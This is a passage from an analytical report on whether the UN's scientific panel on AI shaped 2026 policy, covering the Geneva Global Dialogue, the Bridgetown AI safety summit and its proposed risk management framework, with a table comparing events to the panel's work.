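The sixth premise, that acceptance changes decisions, is the hardest to test because governments were already worried about AI. The number of leaders who raised it at the General Assembly grew from three in 2017 to 135 by September 2026. The worries that led to a report may also have led to the decisions that followed it.

The IPCC's influence on net zero targets is unusually easy to trace. A convincing example of such influence in AI would be similarly traceable, such as a law that cites a finding or a minister who says the evidence persuaded her to change position.

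The panel presented its preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, a week after publishing it. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion of AI before, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. The report may have been the first common reference on AI for many of their diplomats.

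The meeting had little power to make decisions. Under the resolution, its co-chairs write a summary, and the real negotiation is left until 2027. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) describes general appeals for adaptive rules, human rights and a narrower digital divide. These appeals are consistent with the panel's findings, but they would have suited a UN meeting on AI in any recent year.

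The timing also suggests that any effect was small. The consultations that shaped the meeting began in January, two months before the panel first met, and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Participants had therefore largely formed their priorities before they could read the report. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. This difference suggests that governments may act sooner on the panel's findings about unequal access than on those about loss of control.

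### What followed in Bridgetown

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. It ended with a call for governments to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. Guterres wanted it ready within a year and backed by independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Noroeste lists its proposed contents:

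- shared safety measures;
- common approaches to testing;
- clear safeguards and standards;
- basic requirements for transparency;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- help for every country to put these into practice.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described the framework as a structure within which countries could build their own safety arrangements. It would not be a treaty. WAM (2026) reported that Guterres spoke of comparable assessments and common terminology in his opening speech. These would also make a scientific panel's work much easier.

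The panel's members were due to attend, and one of its papers clearly entered the discussion. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes a thematic paper on the value of testing AI in local languages. Panel member Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria told the summit that models do markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. Guterres also wanted to strengthen countries' ability to test AI in their local contexts. This is the closest match between a finding and a proposal, but it doesn't prove that one led to the other. Guterres hopes for about $3 billion in initial pledges to a capacity-building fund, but the summit's declaration names no donors.

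The link to the rest of the framework is weaker. Some of its ideas resemble those in the panel's September brief, but safety researchers had been recommending them for years, and Guterres could have cited the Hugging Face attack even without a brief on it.

The table separates events that used the panel's work from those that only came later.

| Event in 2026 | Connection to the UN panel's work | What came of it |
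|---|---|---|
| Consultations before Geneva, from January | Began before the panel first met | Each group's list of priorities |
| Geneva Dialogue, July | The panel presented its preliminary report | General appeals |
| White House accord, September | Came eight days after the panel's brief; no known link | Voluntary promises by six companies |
| Discussion of languages in Bridgetown, November | Drew on a thematic paper by the panel | A request for money, with no donors named |
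| Call for a risk framework in Bridgetown, November | Similar ideas; no known finding that prompted it | A call for talks |

No law or binding decision in 2026 appears to rest on a finding by either assessment body. The Safety Report's clearest effect was on the UN panel, which borrowed its "evidence dilemma". It is too early to call this limited influence a failure. Governments took two years to get from the IPCC's first report to a climate convention, and the UN panel's first report was only five months old in December.

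The panel could usefully assess methods of estimating risk for the Bridgetown framework. A framework for managing risks needs such a method, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* found no consensus on which is best. Europe's code of practice already calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods without defining them. If governments wrote the panel's conclusions into the framework, anyone could trace their effect.

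Acceptance depends on whether the talks happen. There is no sign yet that the United States or China will join them. Guterres leaves office at the end of December and can only advise his successor to prioritize the framework. Companies have been polite but have not promised much. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", and added that the technology needed to spread more quickly in poorer countries.

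The panel will present its first full report in May 2027. The General Assembly will review its wider agreement on digital technology in the session that opens that September. Governments have no power over the panel's text, but after reading the report they may use that review to decide whether the panel continues and on what terms.
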